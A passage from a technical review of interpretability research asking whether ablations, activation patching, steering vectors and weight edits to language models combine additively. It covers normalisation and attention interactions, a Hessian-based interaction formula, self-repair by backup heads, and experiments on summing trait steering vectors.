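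John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the sums in the residual stream guarantee much less than researchers often assume. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 does not simply change by v, because the layers in between receive a different input and write different outputs. Even a network without residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one for the latest layer and zero for the others, but this doesn't mean that edits to it add up. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works in practice, and suggests that residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use the stream additively. He is right that the architecture doesn't guarantee this. The straight-line approximation does hold for small enough changes, but it holds for any smooth network and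 doesn't specify how small the changes must be.

### Where interactions arise

Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. A common version, root-mean-square normalisation, divides each coordinate r by the root mean square of all the coordinates:

N(r) = γr / √(mean of r² + ε),

where γ is a learned scale and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adding to one coordinate therefore shrinks the others. Take a stream with only two coordinates, (1, 1), and set γ to 1. The root mean square is 1, so normalisation changes nothing. If an edit raises the second coordinate to 7, the root mean square rises to 5, and the first coordinate comes out as 0.2 instead of 1 although nobody touched it.

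A real stream has thousands of coordinates, so a single neuron barely changes its length. Suppose an edit adds a vector that is 1% as long as the stream and at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, this lengthens the stream by only 0.005%. A hundred such edits in unrelated directions lengthen it by 0.5%. But a hundred in the same direction lengthen it by 41%, and normalisation then shrinks everything else in the stream by 29%.

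Normalisation is probably not the main source of interaction, at least in older models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed every normalisation layer from the 2019 GPT-2 language models with only a small increase in prediction error. They could then calculate each component's direct effect on the logits exactly. But attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effects of patching with a linear approximation, did not become significantly more accurate, so most of the nonlinearity must come from the attention and MLP layers.

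An attention head multiplies quantities that different edits may change. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and their product is a score. If one edit changes the query from q to q + a and another changes the key from k to k + b, the score becomes

(q + a)(k + b) = qk + ak + qb + ab,

and ab is an interaction. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. With two tokens, this is the S-shaped curve from the previous section, so edits can strengthen each other when the head barely attends to a token and weaken each other when it already attends to little else.

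Finally, the head multiplies each weight by the content it copies. Suppose one edit raises a weight from 0.1 to 0.5 and another raises the content from 1 to 3. Separately they add 0.4 and 0.2 to the output, but together they add 1.4, raising it from 0.1 to 1.5. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, notes that no single number limits how strongly attention can respond to a change in its input. A limit exists only for particular activations, so one would have to recalculate it for every prompt.

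Neurons multiply as well. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes that a gated design called SwiGLU has replaced older activation functions such as GELU. The activation of such a neuron is

activation = σ(g·x) × (u·x),

where x is the normalised stream, g and u are two vectors of weights, and σ is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs. If the gate σ(g·x) is 0.5 and the other factor is 2, the activation is 1. Doubling either factor gives 2, but doubling both gives 4, so the interaction is as large as each separate effect. Thresholds cause interactions too, as they did with yes/no choices: two edits may each be too small to activate a silent neuron but activate it together.

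Products may also be part of how models represent meaning. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse autoencoder, whose features normally add, with terms for products of two or three features. A product term can distinguish the company Starbucks from a text that merely mentions both "star" and "coffee", which a sum cannot do. Across four language models, the extended autoencoder's features were about 8% better on average at detecting concepts than the additive version's. But it reconstructed the activations only about as accurately, so a sum still describes the activations well, even if it misses some of their meaning.

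Some recent models no longer use a plain sum. *mHC* (2025) develops a design with several parallel streams instead of one, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four streams, mixed in proportions that depend on the token. In the model of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), outputs still add within blocks of eight layers, but later layers read an average of the blocks, weighted by a softmax. Increasing one block's weight reduces the weight left for the others, so an edit that alters the weights changes how much every earlier contribution counts. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several.

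### Neurons in the same layer and in different layers

Neurons in the same layer receive the same input and do not receive one another's output. Ablating one leaves the activations of the others unchanged, so ablating two changes the layer's output by exactly the sum of their contributions. Any interaction between them must come from nonlinearity in later steps. Neurons in different layers can also interact because the later neuron's input depends on the earlier one's output.

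When one neuron activates another, the effects of ablating them can interact even if every step is linear. Suppose an early neuron raises an honesty score by 3 points directly and by another 2 by activating a later neuron, which raises the score by 6 in total. Ablating the early neuron lowers the score by 5 points, and ablating the later one lowers it by 6. Ablating both lowers it by 9 instead of 11, because adding the separate effects counts the 2 shared points twice. Adding a fixed amount to each activation, as steering does, would cause no interaction in this example, since neither addition depends on the other.

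Khemais analyses the simplest real case, an attention head and the MLP that follows it in the same block. Ablating the head changes the MLP's input, so an estimate that holds the MLP's activations fixed has an error roughly proportional to the head's output. Ablating only the MLP causes no such error, because the head has already run.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested whether neurons in the same layer interact less than neurons in different layers. In each of four models, they ablated all 105 pairs of the 15 neurons that seemed most important for one behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by an average of 6% for pairs in the same layer and 26% for pairs in different layers. In Qwen3-4B, the figures were 2.0% and 2.6%, too close to tell apart. In the other two models, the effects of ablating single neurons were too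 small to measure.

The Llama result fits the prediction. But it may understate how much same-layer neurons interact in earlier layers, because many of its same-layer pairs were in the model's last layer, where no later layer processes their output. Liu and colleagues describe same-layer effects as exactly additive, which is true of the layer's output but not necessarily of the model's answer.

### A formula for the interaction

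Patching experiments use two prompts, for example one about a woman and one about a man. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ask how much the effect of patching one component depends on the rest of the model. They divide the stream, at the point where the component writes to it, into the component's own output and everything else that arrives there, which they call the bypass. For an attention head, the bypass consists of what earlier layers have written and what the other heads in its layer write. Each part can take its value from either prompt, which gives four possible runs. The interaction is the change in the score when both parts switch prompts, minus the changes when each switches alone. They prove that

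interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. Both are vectors with one number per coordinate of the stream. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the score's sensitivity to coordinate i changes as coordinate j increases. The bar means that H is averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The ᵀ (transpose) turns δ_M from a column into a row, so the product is a single number. That number is the sum, over every pair of coordinates i and j, of the component's change in i times the bypass's change in j times the averaged entry in row i and column j.

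The proof applies the fundamental theorem of calculus twice. The component's effect is the integral of the score's slope in the direction δ_M, along the path from one output to the other. The interaction is this effect with one bypass minus the effect with the other, so it depends on how much the slope changes between the two bypasses. That change is the integral along δ_B of the score's second derivative in the directions δ_M and δ_B.

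For example, if the score is the product of two coordinates, z₁z₂, as in a gated neuron, its sensitivity to z₁ is z₂. The Hessian therefore has 1 in its two mixed entries and 0 elsewhere. If the component adds 3 to z₁ and the bypass adds 2 to z₂, the interaction is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, whatever the starting values. If both add only to z₁, the interaction is zero.

The formula also gives an upper limit:

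|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × largest curvature,

where the double bars mean the length of a vector, and the largest curvature is the greatest second derivative in any direction within the parallelogram. Halving both changes halves their separate effects, roughly, but divides this limit by four. The interaction is zero if either part stays the same, or if the rest of the computation is affine (a constant plus a linear function) between the four runs. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the output of each of six heads in GPT-2 gradually from one prompt's value to the other's, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

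The same proof also applies to two edits that change the stream at the same point. The interaction between two steering vectors u and v in one layer is uᵀH̄v. For two neurons in the same layer, u and v are their output vectors, each multiplied by the change in that neuron's activation. Khemais derives a similar expression for weight edits in two different layers, but has not yet turned it into a usable limit that covers all the layers in between.

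### Many small interactions

Suppose that each of n neurons adds 0.1 to a score and that every pair has an interaction of −0.001, only 1% of a single effect. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

total = 0.1n − 0.001 × n(n − 1)/2.

The last column of the table gives the typical error of the additive prediction if the interactions have the same size but random signs:

| Neurons | Pairs | Sum of separate effects | Total if every interaction is negative | Typical error with random signs |
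|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 190 | 2 | 1.81 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10 | 5.05 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

If the interactions have random signs, the size of their total typically grows with the square root of the number of pairs, which is roughly proportional to n. The sum of the effects also grows in proportion to n, so the error stays at about 0.7% of the sum however many neurons one edits. If all the interactions are negative, the hundredth neuron adds only 0.001 to the score and further neurons lower it, as in the earlier example of overshooting an optimum. The last row includes only pairwise interactions, but in a real model, interactions among larger groups would probably matter well before 200 neurons.

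The Hessian formula suggests that the signs of the interactions will often not be random. Someone who wants to make a model more honest will look for neurons that push the stream in an "honest" direction, so the neurons' output vectors will share a component in that direction. Every pair's interaction then includes a term from the score's curvature in that direction, which is negative if the score is levelling off and positive if it is accelerating. Neurons that increase honesty through unrelated directions would share less, so their interactions would cancel more.

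As with probabilities, spreading the change over more neurons doesn't reduce the total interaction. If each neuron alone adds 0.05 instead of 0.1, the interaction between each pair falls to a quarter of its size, −0.00025. But 40 neurons form 780 pairs, so together they add 2 − 0.195 = 1.805, almost the same as 20 neurons that each add 0.1 alone.

Yavuz found a shortfall of this kind in three small models. Groups drawn from sets of twelve neurons had on average about 80% of the sum of their separate effects, although fewer than 2% of pairs interacted detectably. In a group of six, an average pair interaction of −8% of a single neuron's effect would be enough to produce this shortfall. In ablation, redundancy can instead make the joint effect larger than the sum. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a joint effect of 1.30 for eleven attention heads whose separate effects add up to 0.67.

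Liu and colleagues tested much larger groups. They used each neuron's activation and output vector to predict the effect of ablating the group, ignoring changes in later layers. In Qwen3-4B, the error grew from 3.7% for 50 neurons to 8.6% for 1,000. In Llama-3.2-3B, the actual effect was 11% larger than predicted for 50 neurons and 37% larger for 1,000, when about half of the model's answers were degraded. These errors grew much more slowly than the number of neurons, partly because the most influential neurons came first. In Qwen3-4B, the first 50 accounted for more than half of the predicted effect of all 1,000.

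### Superposition and interference weights

According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer in a transformer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Models also seem to represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Features overlap unless their directions are at right angles, and a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions. For example, three equally spaced directions in a plane are 120° apart, so moving the stream one unit along any of them also moves it half a unit backwards along each of the other two.

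With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so raising one feature by 1 changes an unrelated feature by about 0.016. A hundred such edits change the unrelated feature by about 0.16 if their overlaps have random signs, but by about 1.6 if they all push it the same way. A later neuron that responds only when this feature exceeds 1 might not respond to any of the edits alone but respond to all hundred together. Tests of one neuron at a time would not reveal this side effect.

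Giving each feature its own dimensions would prevent most of these problems. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers built with Tracr. This tool compiles program code into a transformer instead of training one, and it stores each variable in its own dimensions. In 99 of the transformers, no component had a measurable interaction with its bypass on any input tested. In the other 30, interactions could arise only where one operation used two quantities that had both changed, such as when comparing two counts.

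When features overlap, unwanted connections form between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note for the AI company Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but the compression also connected unrelated features. They call these extra connections interference weights and describe them as essentially noise that worsens the network's predictions or at least doesn't improve them. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful connections were similar but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic version, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so they could not be identified by size.

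Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" instead raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections usually counteract it, so it does little damage.

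Most interference seems to be harmless in ordinary use. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the predictions, the loss rose by only about 0.01, and the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. But they measured this on text like the training data. An edit could make interference matter by activating a feature more strongly than ordinary text does, or by weakening the connections that counteract an unwanted one. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, though they are not fully convinced. That assumption is riskier for a heavily edited model.

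An engineer also can't delete just one harmful connection. Each connection is a product of weight matrices that it shares with many others, and Turner and colleagues point out that no edit to the model's weights would remove it alone. Changing the shared weights changes many connections at once, which is a reason to expect pleiotropy even from an edit to a single neuron.

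## What ablation and patching show

When researchers switch off random parts of a language model, adding up the parts' individual effects predicts much of the damage. But the sum can be wrong by a factor of nearly two when they switch off a set of parts that can substitute for one another. Both results hold because random ablations almost never remove every member of such a set. An edit to one value is much more likely to remove them all, since the editor deliberately picks parts that have the same effect.

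### A regression on random ablations

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) studied neural networks much as geneticists study populations. In their method, COAR, each run of a network is like an individual, and each component is like a gene the individual may lack.

They take one input, such as a photograph or a question, and switch off a random selection of components, for example 5% of them. They run the network and record the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. After tens of thousands of such runs, they use least-squares regression to fit the formula

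score ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where xᵢ is 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off. The weight wᵢ is an average effect in the geneticists' sense. It estimates how much component i adds to the score, averaged over networks that lack a random 5% of their other components. To test the formula, the team predicts the scores for new random ablations and correlates the predictions with the actual scores.

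Most of the experiments used image classifiers. In one classifier with 22,720 components, the correlation was 0.65 when 5% of the components were off. A simpler method, ablating each component alone in the intact network and adding up the effects, gave a correlation of 0.34. Squaring these figures suggests that the fitted weights account for about 42% of the variance and the separate effects for about 12%. The separate effects were measured in an intact network but used to make predictions about networks missing more than a thousand components.

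In two language models, the correlations were:

| Share of components ablated | GPT-2, short stories | Phi-2, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The components were single rows of weight matrices in GPT-2 and blocks of ten rows in Phi-2. The fitted sums account for roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in GPT-2 and 35% to 45% in Phi-2. Interactions probably don't account for all of the rest, because errors in the fitted weights must also have lowered the correlations. The team estimated 64,512 of these weights from 200,000 runs for each story, and 55,552 from 100,000 runs for each question.

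Shah and colleagues found it surprising that a linear formula works, because the components of such networks interact in highly non-linear ways. It works partly because each fitted weight, as in Fisher's regression, includes as much of each interaction as a straight line can represent. The weights also depend on the ablation rate, as average effects depend on gene frequency. In the image classifier, weights fitted with 5% of components off predicted small ablations better than weights fitted with 10% off, but predicted large ablations worse.

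The weights were good enough to guide edits. A classifier that judged whether celebrities had blond hair was right only 47% of the time for the group it handled worst. The team looked for components whose average weights for that group were very different from those for other images. Zeroing 26 of them raised the group's accuracy to 85%, while overall accuracy fell by 5%. The weights only ranked the components, so the number to remove had to be set separately, which an engineer can do by testing the edited network.

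### Every subset of twelve neurons

A regression on random ablations covers a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Yavuz instead tested every combination within small groups, which is feasible because twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets.

Besides the capital-city questions, Yavuz used questions that take two steps to answer. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but a model that stops after the first step will say Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the first step, such as who the main character is. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the model then preferred the answer to the first step in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of twelve random neurons never had this effect.

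He then compared the effect of each subset on the margin between the two answers with the sum of its neurons' separate effects:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of the scaled sum (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Actual effect relative to the sum | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs with a detectable interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Changed answers that two non-overlapping subsets could each change | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

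This is a stricter test than COAR's, because the formula uses effects measured one neuron at a time and has only one free parameter, the overall scale. The sum of the individual effects ranks the subsets well but overestimates their effects by about a quarter.

The low number of interacting pairs may be an undercount. Yavuz ran these models at low numerical precision, so he counted an interaction only if it was at least three times the rounding noise, a threshold of 0.4 to 1.5 logits depending on the model. Replacing all twelve activations typically moved the margin by about 8 logits, so the average neuron contributed well under 1 logit. The test could therefore have missed an interaction half as large as a typical neuron's effect.

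In the last row of the table, either of two separate groups was enough to change the answer. Redundancy could explain this, but so could perfectly additive neurons. Suppose each of twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, so three separate groups can each do it. If the margin starts at 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight overlap. The data fit the additive explanation. Separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 answers with a starting margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures may exaggerate the contrast.

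The groups also worked on rephrased versions of their own question, where the ranking of the 4,096 subsets hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). On its own question, a group typically moved the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its starting value, more than enough to change the answer. On a different question, the same neurons moved the margin by only 0.1 to 0.2 times its starting value, even with activations taken from that question's own first step.

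By contrast, the capital-city neurons affected all twenty new questions, and the same neuron had the largest effect on each. This is a problem for editing values, because a disposition has to hold across many situations, and the only group of neurons that acted so broadly seems to have supported the task in general. One task in one small model can't show how common such neurons are, but someone who selects neurons for broad, additive effects on a test may find many of them.

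### Whether pair interactions accumulate

Errors in predicting the effects of pairs of neurons may cancel, so the prediction for a whole group can still be accurate. Liu and colleagues tested this on scores that compare two sets of logits, such as those for words that begin a refusal ("Sorry") and a compliant answer ("Sure"). They measured the interactions of 184 pairs among the 30 most important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, and of 43 pairs among the top 20 in Qwen3-4B.

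Liu and colleagues then added up the pairs' interactions on each of 16 prompts. If these interactions were why single-neuron effects fail to predict the joint effect, their total should be largest on the prompts where the prediction is worst. They found correlations of only 0.20 and 0.18 and concluded that the interactions are mostly noise that does not accumulate. But 16 prompts are too few to establish this, because the result would be compatible even with a true correlation of 0.6.

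In the test of 105 pairs in each of four models, described in the previous section, measurement noise hid any interactions in two of the models. Pair tests work best when a few neurons have strong effects. They will be least informative if a disposition depends on thousands of weak neurons, which is also when someone making an additive edit would most need the results.

### Heads that replace one another

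The best-studied failure of the additive model involves attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. Eight others are known as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports how far the margin between the right and the wrong name fell from its starting value of 2.57 when these heads were ablated:

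| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The sum of the heads' individual effects is nearly right for the name movers and fairly close for the backups. But the interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the total loss. Someone who tested each group only separately would miss this interaction and probably conclude that the heads' effects add.

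The heads' direct contributions to the margin explain what happens. In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52, almost as much as the whole margin. Removing them raises the backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The other 133 heads, which nobody had labelled as backups, go from subtracting 0.77 to adding 0.39, so they make up for about as much of the loss as the backups do. To confirm that the backups' response matters, the experimenters removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their original values, and the margin fell by 0.57 more than it had the first time.

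Earlier researchers had found such self-repair in other forms. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, McGrath and colleagues described it in 2023 as the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for ablated ones. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to normalisation. Normalisation seems to explain only a small part of the response here, since the backups' importance still grew about 81% as much with the rescaling held fixed.

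Self-repair also occurs when the intervention is weaker. In a separate run, the experimenters reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps. The first step lowered the margin by 0.08 and the last by 0.04, while the backups' output grew steadily. Multiplying the first step's loss by four would predict a total loss of 0.32, but the actual loss was 0.23.

### Finding a dormant backup

An engineer might hope to identify backups in the intact model and include them in the edit. That can be impossible. Let q be 1 when the main component is on and 0 when it is off, let b be the same for its backup, and let the score be

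score = q + (1 − q)b.

When the main component is on, q = 1 and the score is 1 for any value of b. Ablating the backup then doesn't change the score, and neither does slightly changing its activation, so gradient-based methods also give it a weight of zero. A component with no role at all would give the same results. When the main component is off, the score equals b, so it depends entirely on the backup. These two components are the redundant pair from the start of the report.

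*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, with the main components on and with them off, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. The change in effect equals the sum of the interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed components. Measuring it takes two runs of the model per candidate on each prompt, whereas measuring each interaction separately would require testing every subset of the removed components.

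When one of the eight known backup heads was compared with a head outside that group, this ranking put the backup higher 94% of the time. A ranking by single ablations in the intact model did so 60% of the time, not much better than chance. But the method requires knowing the main components. When the experimenters removed three wrong heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, the figure fell from 94% to 40%.

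The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, the experimenters removed four heads that help the model continue repeated sequences, and ten more that the method had selected. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones. In three of the models, however, removing the next ten heads of the same kind instead of the selected ten did even more damage.

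### One head with two different effects

Interactions can also change which components seem important. Researchers can patch a head in two directions. They can run the model on the original prompt and replace the head's activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt, which removes the head's contribution, or they can run the model on the contrasting prompt and restore the head's original activation. If the head's effect did not depend on the rest of the model, both methods would give the same number. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the difference between the two numbers is exactly the interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

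Restoring one name mover head in GPT-2 small raises the margin by 2.58, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.29. Of the 144 heads, it ranks first in importance when measured by restoring and twelfth when measured by removing. By contrast, heads that detect a repeated name matter when removed, but restoring one alone has almost no effect because the inputs it needs are missing.

The two rankings of heads agree closely when the prompts are very similar and diverge when they are not:

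| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Choosing the name, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.92 |
| Choosing the name, with no repeated name in the contrasting prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.51 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.51 |
| Choosing the name, with no repeated name in the contrasting prompt | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
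| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete a span of years with a year later than the first. With a correlation of 0.10 between the two directions of patching, the list of most important heads depends almost entirely on which direction is used. An engineer who picked components from one list could miss most of those on the other. The correlations also fell in the larger GPT-2 models, which is some reason to doubt that additivity improves with size.

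Removing some heads can even reverse the effect of removing another. One head in GPT-2 small pushes towards the wrong name, so removing it raises the margin by 1.25. But removing it after the name movers are gone lowers the margin by 0.27. As explained earlier, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can make such effects additive.

The same reversal occurs in a much larger group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the 144 heads into the 26 that earlier research had identified as responsible for this task and the other 118. Removing the 26 lowered the margin by 4.75, and removing the 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added, removing all 144 would lower the margin by 6.19, but it lowered it by only 3.68, less than removing the 26 alone. The 118 heads therefore help when the 26 are working but favour the wrong name when the 26 are removed.

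### Answers that depend on combinations

In some tasks, an additive formula can't represent the correct answer at all. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, gave models prompts such as: a conference runs from January to March, which is the same length of time as from May to what month? If A, B and C are the three months in the prompt, numbered in order, the answer is

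C + (B − A),

counting on from December to January.

With twelve choices for each month, there are 1,728 prompts, and every answer is equally common among them for any given A and for any given pair of months. The effects of single months and the interactions between any two therefore give no information about the answer, which depends on the combination of all three. Similarly, the separate effects of the two genes that reverse each other's effects gave no information about the outcome when both genes had a frequency of one half.

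The team split the model's activation at the last token into an average over all prompts, a part for each month (A, B and C) alone, a part for each pair and a part for the three-way combination. For example, the part for the pair A and B is the average activation for those two months across all values of C, minus the overall average and the parts for A alone and B alone. The team then subtracted one part at a time from the activation and let the model continue.

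In Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer was normally among the model's top three about 85% of the time. Subtracting the interaction between A and B made this figure drop sharply around layers 15 to 17 of 32. After layer 17, subtracting the three-way interaction caused the drop instead. The model apparently works out the interval first and then applies it to the third month. Subtracting either of the other two pair interactions made little difference, so an interaction can be present in the activations with little effect on the answer. From layer 18, the model did slightly better than normal with only the average and the three-way interaction kept.

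Arora and colleagues repeated the experiments in six other models with up to 24 billion parameters. The interactions in these experiments show that behaviour can depend on a part of the activations that no sum of single effects captures. They do not show that the effects of ablating neurons are not additive, because they are interactions between words in the prompt, not between neurons. Values may well involve such combinations. For example, whether a model tells an unwelcome truth depends both on what is true and on what the user wants to hear.

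### Why random ablations miss redundancy

A simple calculation shows how a good additive fit and a large failure can occur in the same model. Suppose a score depends on two pairs of components. One pair adds 1 point only if both members are on, and the other pair is redundant, adding 1 point if at least one member is on. An experimenter switches off each of the four components at random in 10% of runs.

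The first pair is the two-gene example with both genes at a frequency of 0.9, so its additive variance is 0.1458 and its interaction variance 0.0081. The redundant pair loses its point only when both members are off, which makes it the same example at a frequency of 0.1, with variances of 0.0018 and 0.0081. Together, the additive share is

(0.1458 + 0.0018) / (0.1458 + 0.0018 + 0.0081 + 0.0081) = 0.90.

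An additive formula thus accounts for 90% of the variance, although none of the components acts independently. Its predictions for particular ablations are much less accurate:

| Components removed | Actual loss | Sum of separate losses | Loss according to the best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the pair that needs both | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both of the pair that needs both | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
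| One of the redundant pair | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both of the redundant pair | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The fit is good because the experimenter rarely removes both members of a pair. If r is the fraction of components switched off, the additive share for these two pairs is

(1 − 2r(1 − r)) / (1 − r(1 − r)),

which for small r is close to 1 − r:

| Ablation rate | Additive share | Runs in which both redundant components are off |
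|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.01% |

An experimenter can therefore get a better additive fit just by removing fewer components at a time. This may be one reason COAR's correlations for GPT-2 rose from 0.83 to 0.89 as the ablation rate fell from 5% to 1%. Larger redundant sets are even harder to detect. If each head were off in 10% of runs, all eleven name movers and backups would be off together in one run in 100 billion, and COAR used at most 200,000 runs per input.

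Yavuz's results are less open to this objection. He tested every subset equally often, which is the same as switching each neuron with a probability of 50%. At that probability, the additive share for the two pairs would be only 67%, so his fits of 0.84 to 0.90 suggest that the effects within his groups were close to additive. But he chose half of each group for strong separate effects and the other half for strong estimated effects in the intact model. A dormant backup has neither, so his selection would usually have missed it. Leaving out backups can be misleading, because the name movers' effects in GPT-2 also looked additive until someone removed them together with their eight backups.

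### From single answers to dispositions

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and tasks with one correct next word, such as a name, a capital or a month. The scores usually covered only the first token of the answer, and Yavuz changed activations at a single position in the text. Of the ablation experiments, the refusal test came closest to measuring a disposition, but it also measured only how the answer begins. A model can begin its answer with "Sorry" for many reasons, and its values can show much later in a conversation.

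Self-repair could be weaker or stronger for dispositions than for name movers. Backups can easily replace name movers because they do nearly the same job. Honesty probably depends on many different computations, and not all of them can replace one another. But training rewards honest answers in many different situations, so a model may learn several routes to the same behaviour. The null result for hallucination neurons, described at the start of the report, may be an example.

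Researchers could test this directly with the methods in this section. They could choose a group of neurons that affect honesty, measure the effects of its subsets, and check which other components become more important once the group is off. This check takes longer for neurons than for heads because there are many more neurons. Scoring all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 48 prompts took about six seconds on one graphics processor. At the same speed, scoring the model's roughly 37,000 neurons would take about 25 minutes.

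## Adding several steering vectors or weight changes

The effects of two steering vectors can add almost perfectly at moderate strengths, but at high strengths the vectors often weaken each other or make the model incoherent. Similarly, two weight changes usually combine better than three, and a long series can ruin a model. These experiments come closer to editing values than most ablation studies, because many of them involve traits such as compassion or sycophancy and score whole responses instead of a single word.

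### How researchers compute and sum steering vectors

A steering vector is usually the mean activation with a trait minus the mean activation without it. For sycophancy, researchers write one instruction telling the model to flatter the user and another telling it not to. The model answers the same questions under each instruction, and the researchers average the residual stream at one layer over the answer tokens, separately for each instruction.

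In a stream with two coordinates, subtracting an average of (1, 1) from an average of (3, 1) would give the vector (2, 0). The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of answers share, such as their topics. Any other consistent difference remains, so if the flattering answers are also longer, the vector will partly represent length.

To steer towards several traits at one layer, researchers add the vectors, each with its own strength:

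new activation = x + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … .

The activation at that layer changes by exactly this sum. Whether the effects on behaviour also add depends on the layers that follow.

### All pairs of 19 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including hyperbole, sarcasm, optimism and agreeableness, in Qwen3-8B. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for each trait. Three traits were default traits, meaning they scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. The other 16 scored below 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points with it.

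For each pair, the team added both vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5, the highest they used, and compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone. They counted both traits as kept if both scores were at least 50 and neither had fallen by more than 20 points. They counted one trait as kept if it scored at least 50 and the other had fallen by more than 20 points, and both as lost if both had fallen by more than 20.

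| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Kept both | Kept one | Lost both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two default traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default trait | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| No default trait | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

All 40 pairs that lost both traits consisted of traits the model does not show by default. Zeng and colleagues describe default traits as anchors because, when one is paired with a non-default trait, the non-default trait is the one that disappears. A simpler explanation is that the model would show a default trait even without its vector, so the trait disappears only if the other vector suppresses it. The rule rests on just three default traits, at least one of which appears in each of the 51 pairs in the first two rows.

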